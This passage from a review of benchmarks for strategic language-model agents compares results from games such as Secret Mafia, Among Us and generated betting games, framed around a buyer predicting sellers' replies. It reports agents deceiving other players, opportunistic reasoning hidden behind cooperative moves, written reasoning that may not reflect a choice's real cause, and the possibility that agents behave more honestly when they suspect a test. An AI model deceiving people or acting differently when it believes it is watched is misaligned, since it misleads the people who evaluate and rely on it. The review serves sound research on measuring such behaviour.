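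The difference can affect how much a buyer gains. Suppose all 100 offers were for $700, the buyer values the item at $800, and the agent would always accept $720. Offering $700 is better only if its chance of acceptance is above 80%. A buyer using the constant forecast always offers $700 and gains $90 on average. A buyer using the second predictor offers $720 when the forecast is 0.6 and $700 otherwise, and gains $98 on average. If the second predictor had forecast 0.85 before the refusals, its AUC would still be 1, but the buyer would offer $700 every time and gain the same $90 as with the constant forecast.

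### Why winning is weak evidence

Most tests of strategic agents report who won. An agent can win because it predicted its opponents well, but also because it had an easier role or its opponents made mistakes.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) shows how much opponents' mistakes can matter. Its organisers ran a competition in 2025 with 944 agents from 76 teams, and checked how often agents made moves that the rules didn't allow. These are the figures for the final stage:

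| Game | Games with an error | What followed an invalid move |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 0% | The software played "cooperate" instead |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | One retry, then the game ended |
| Codenames | 38.6% | The game ended |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | Silent correction or one retry |

In Secret Mafia, six players with hidden roles discuss who belongs to the mafia and vote to remove suspects. The top-ranked agent in the division for small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one other player made an error in 129 of them. Opponents' errors ended 61 of those games early. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12, so players had little time to work out anyone's role. An agent could rank high largely by following the rules when others didn't.

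The organisers suggest that in other competitions, the ranking mostly reflects which agents survive other players' failures if more than about 30% of games contain errors and broken-off games typically stop before half the normal length. The clean record in the prisoner's dilemma may also be misleading, because an agent that couldn't format its answer would have looked cooperative.

Even error-free wins may not require much understanding of others. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the round. A good division can win without any estimate of what the opponent believes. One team's program won 78.4% of its games with a network of 6.8 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the language models that many other teams used.

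To make later results comparable, the organisers froze a set of strong agents that rarely made errors. New agents can play against them offline in matches that include 96 games of Secret Mafia with balanced roles. Using these opponents removes much of the distortion from opponents' errors, but they are all small models, and developers could tune new agents to beat them in particular.

Another approach is to measure how closely an agent's choices follow its payoffs, whether or not it wins. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) does this with an equilibrium in which players usually, but not always, choose the better option, and expect others to make the same kind of errors. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). If a seller expects $30 from accepting an offer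 and $56 from waiting, it waits half the time with λ = 0 and 93% of the time with λ = 0.1. A low λ can be misleading if the agent cares about something the payoffs leave out, such as fairness.

### Asking agents what they believe

Mirakhor's benchmark, AmongUs-X, measures beliefs directly. It uses the game Among Us, in which crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while one or two impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to remove. Agents running on 21 language models played 8,718 games. Before and after every discussion, each agent privately gave the probability that each other player was an impostor. The simulator recorded the true roles and everyone's movements, so it could score both the beliefs and the alibis.

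When different models played each other, crewmates' win records correlated at 0.81 with the accuracy of their beliefs. For impostors, the correlation between winning and lowering others' suspicion was only 0.22, and the true figure could be zero. Impostors' wins correlated more strongly, at 0.47, with a combined measure of kills and survival. In 26 of 37 pairs of models, the crewmates won more often whichever model played them, so an overall win rate is a poor measure of how well a model forms accurate beliefs or lowers suspicion.

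In games between copies of one model, suspicion of impostors rose during discussions by an average of 0.5 to 17 percentage points, depending on which of the 21 models was playing. Mirakhor's conclusion that impostors won without ever successfully deceiving anyone goes too far. For the model with the smallest increase, the change had a standard deviation of 15 points across meetings, so suspicion must have fallen in many of them. Crewmates also shared evidence in these discussions, and suspicion might have risen further if the impostor had said nothing.

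The software also made lying harder. Although it gave impostors a ready-made alibi and three possible lies, it checked players' claims about their movements and could add "LIE DETECTED" to a listener's prompt. Buyers rarely have software that flags lies for them. Still, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) found something similar in 1,100 games of Among Us. Agents deceived mainly by being vague rather than by lying outright. They deceived more under social pressure, but deception rarely helped them win.

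Mirakhor also describes detecting impostors as a solved problem, but a simple baseline casts doubt on that. Suppose a crewmate gave every other player the same probability, based only on the number of impostors at the start. The agents' average Brier scores, again from games between copies, compare with this guess as follows:

| Players | Agents' beliefs | Same guess for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.13 | 0.19 |
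| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The agents clearly beat the guess when there was one impostor, but not when there were two. The comparison is rough because the proportions change as players die or leave. The agents' beliefs may still have ranked the right suspects first.

The thesis also reports nearly perfect calibration, with errors of at most 0.018 when different models played each other. In the supporting table, only 2% to 6% of the players that crewmates judged were impostors. Under the rules, at least one in five of the other living players should be an impostor, so there is probably a mistake in the data or its description. Even if the 2% figure were right, an agent that always gave a 0% chance that a player was an impostor would have a calibration error of only about 0.02 without ever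 identifying one.

Spotting deception may also be too simple a test. A crewmate can do well by voting against whoever seems to be lying, without asking why. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) makes this harder by adding a jester, a player who benefits from attracting suspicion, so the others have to decide whose deception to act on. A bargaining test could similarly use two sellers that both refuse $680, one because its limit is $700 and the other because it hopes for more. The buyer would need to work out each seller's reason to know which one is worth another offer.

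### Games that models haven't seen

A language model may play poker or the prisoner's dilemma well because its training text discusses those games extensively. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a program to generate new two-player betting games with different cards, betting rounds, auctions and rules about what each player can see. In one game, each player has three cards from an eight-card deck and can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A model is very unlikely to have memorised the solution to such a game, though it can still use what it knows about betting in general.

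Twelve models played 40,412 matches of 50 such games. GPT-6 Astra came first, although its lead over the next three was too small to be certain. The researchers also had language models write complete strategies as programs, and tested how well other models played against them. Sometimes the players could read the program's strategy and sometimes they couldn't. In five games, the researchers could calculate the best possible response exactly. In these scores, 0 is the worst response and 1 the best, and values slightly above 1 reflect sampling error:

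| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

This comparison helps show whether an agent does badly because it predicts poorly or because it responds poorly to a correct prediction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded almost perfectly once they knew what the opponent would do, so their losses in the hidden condition came mainly from not knowing the opponent's moves. Llama had the same information and apparently couldn't use it, though its scores are imprecise. The sellers in the car negotiations also gained nothing from learning the buyer's priorities, but those agents had ten terms to trade, and no program gave them exact moves to respond to.

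GenStrat is less suited to testing how well agents learn about each other. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches and no information about who the opponent was. So it isn't surprising that models that reasoned more about the opponent didn't earn more. Repeated matches against the same hidden program would test prediction better, since the program's moves would gradually reveal its strategy.

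### Reading an agent's reasoning and messages

Outcomes can hide why an agent acted as it did. A seller's agent might deliver ten cheap items honestly because it is reliable, or because it plans to cheat on an expensive one. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, try to tell such cases apart by scoring actions, written reasoning and messages separately. Eleven models and 50 people played 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflicted. These are three models' average scores in the hardest group of games, which involved private information and hidden roles:

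| Model | Actions | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

The two models with the best reasoning scores communicated poorly. Xie and colleagues also found opportunistic reasoning alongside cooperative moves, which counting the moves alone would not reveal. People were more consistent than the models across the three measures, even though the best models got better results.

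Researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning shows the real cause of its choice. The argument for reading it is that a model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so a sentence like "the buyer will leave if I hold at $740" can influence the price that follows. But a model can also write a convincing explanation for a choice it would have made anyway, and a judge that scores the reasoning may then reward good writing. M3-Bench used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and also tested it, although it didn't give itself the highest scores.

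Stated beliefs have a similar problem. For the 11 open models in AmongUs-X, Mirakhor measured beliefs using both the probability that the agent wrote down and how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a player was the impostor. The two methods usually agreed on the main suspect, but the written probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the others were more spread out. A tester who wants probabilities as well as a ranking could therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent depending on the method.

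An agent's written reasoning can help predict its actions even if it doesn't cause them. In tests by Levy and colleagues, forecasts of a model's answers were clearly worse without the reasoning. A tester can check whether a particular reason matters by editing it, but only if the tester controls the agent. If the tester replaces the sentence about the buyer leaving with "the buyer will pay $740" and the agent's price doesn't change, the belief that the buyer would leave probably wasn't the reason for the price.

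### Whether one score is enough

*Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) tested whether a single rating can summarise how well an agent deals with others. Eight models played 928 games for two to five players, including games about dividing a coalition's gains and sharing a fishery. In every round, agents talked in pairs, privately predicted what the others would do, and then chose their own moves.

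The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess. GPT-5 scored highest, at 1603, and Mistral Small 3 lowest, at 1420. Under the Elo formula, that gap means GPT-5 should outperform Mistral about 74% of the time. This is consistent with the results, in which Mistral outperformed GPT-5 in about a quarter of comparisons.

Ratings alone predicted, with an AUC of 0.67, which of two agents would score higher. Adjusting for each game separately raised this only to 0.69, and giving each model several hidden skills instead of one didn't help much either. Using traits measured during play raised the AUC to 0.82. A single rating therefore captures a real difference between models but leaves out a lot.

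The traits included how accurately an agent predicted others, how accurately others predicted it (transparency), how much its messages influenced them and how far ahead it planned. Influence, transparency and adaptability predicted success better than theory of mind or deep planning did. Transparency helps when players need to coordinate, but a buyer whose limit is easy to guess may pay more.

The AUC makes the ranking of traits look more certain than it is. Another language model scored several of the traits by reading the games, and because it could see how well each agent was doing, it may have rated winning agents as more adaptable. On a scale from 0 to 3, two judges gave the same score in 54% of cases and were within one point of each other in 81%, but random scoring would put them within one point about 62% of the time. Theory of mind was instead measured as the accuracy of an agent's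 predictions, and this stricter measure may partly explain its weaker result.

There is little reason to choose a predictor by its overall social rating. A buyer that needs to know whether a seller will accept $700 should compare how well predictors answer that question.

### What 2,099 agents can show

Sohail and colleagues tested four models in 2,099 runs, 399 of the inspection game and 1,700 of rock-paper-scissors, always against a fixed algorithm. The runs precisely measure each model's habits under the one or two prompts it was given, but for a claim about AI agents in general, the sample size is closer to four than to 2,099.

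The study's most useful contribution to testing is its second check on explanations. The researchers first compared several descriptions of how a player might choose in the inspection game. In the simplest, the player repeats whatever has paid well. In the most advanced, the player also considers how its own moves will influence the opponent. They picked the description that best fitted each group's choices, and then simulated new games with it to see whether the same behaviour appeared. These are the shares of rounds in which the employee worked, without the extra prediction step:

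| Player | Real games | Simulated games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 59% |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 66% |

The advanced description fitted people and GPT-5 best, and players simulated from it chose to work about as often as they did. The simplest description fitted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek best, but players simulated from it behaved nothing like the real ones, so it was only the least bad of the candidates. Even the description of GPT-5 was incomplete, because the simulated players switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5. A buyer who fits a concession rule to a seller's offers can run the same check by simulating whole negotiations and comparing their length, final prices and failure rate with the real ones.

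In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5's choices suggested that it judged its opponents' depth of reasoning more accurately than people did. But runs that judged depth more accurately didn't reliably score higher. The runs may have been too similar for a link to show up, so it is unclear how much this ability contributed to GPT-5's good results. Telling some runs the opponent's correct depth and others a wrong one would test this directly.

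### From games to markets

The best evidence that results carry over to other games comes from GenStrat. Shadarevian and colleagues used the same software to build six other kinds of game, including a market and a negotiation. The betting results predicted how ten models would rank in each, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.88 and a combined correlation of 0.95. The combined correlation was still 0.90 when the researchers held the models' scores on a general chatbot leaderboard constant, so the result wasn't just due to some models being better at everything. With only ten models, though, the true value of this adjusted correlation could be as low as 0.34.

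That is good evidence that strategic ability carries over between artificial games, but much weaker evidence that a forecast about a particular seller will be accurate in a real market, where sellers have customers, habits and fixed rules that the software doesn't include. Rankings can also change within one market. In the simulated freight trade described earlier, the program that earned the most when carriers were scarce usually failed to win a match when shippers were scarce.

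A company can test a predictor without much risk by having it forecast sellers' replies during real negotiations while the company's buying agent ignores the forecasts. The company can then score the forecasts against the actual replies. It sees replies only to offers the agent made, so if the agent never offers less than $690, the company can't learn whether the forecasts for $660 were right. When two offers look about equally good, the agent can choose between them at random, so that over time the company collects replies to both.

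If the forecasts pass, the company can let the agent use them in a random half of its negotiations and compare the average gain in the two halves. It should count failed negotiations as a gain of zero. Otherwise, the average would include only the sellers that accepted, and a predictor that encourages very low offers could look successful.

### When an agent suspects a test

A seller's agent might be more honest or more patient when it suspects a test. There seems to be no direct evidence of this from bargaining, but it is plausible. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* found that models form different expectations of human and artificial opponents, so their beliefs about a situation can affect how they play. Many test prompts also make it obvious that the agent is being tested, because they mention players, rounds and points.

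Shoresh and colleagues came closest to checking this by giving each game two stories, such as a fight between cowboys or between pirates. A model's measured traits in one version correlated at 0.39 with its traits in the other, compared with about zero between different models. Each model therefore behaved somewhat consistently across stories, but much of the behaviour varied, partly through chance. Both versions were clearly games, so the results don't show how an agent acts when it thinks the stakes are real.

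A better experiment would keep the price limits, offers and deadline the same and change only how real the negotiation looks. Half of the agents would bargain for points in a labelled game, and the other half would handle what looks like an ordinary order, with a product page and a delivery address. If the agents accept $700 much more often in the labelled game, a predictor trained on such games will overestimate how often agents accept offers in real negotiations. Searching the agents' reasoning for words like "test" would also help, but an agent could react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

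The tester can't change the prompt of someone else's agent, but can buy a few items from it as a normal customer and compare the predictor's forecasts with the agent's replies. These purchases cost more than simulated ones, so they are best used as a final check on a predictor that has already done well in cheaper tests.
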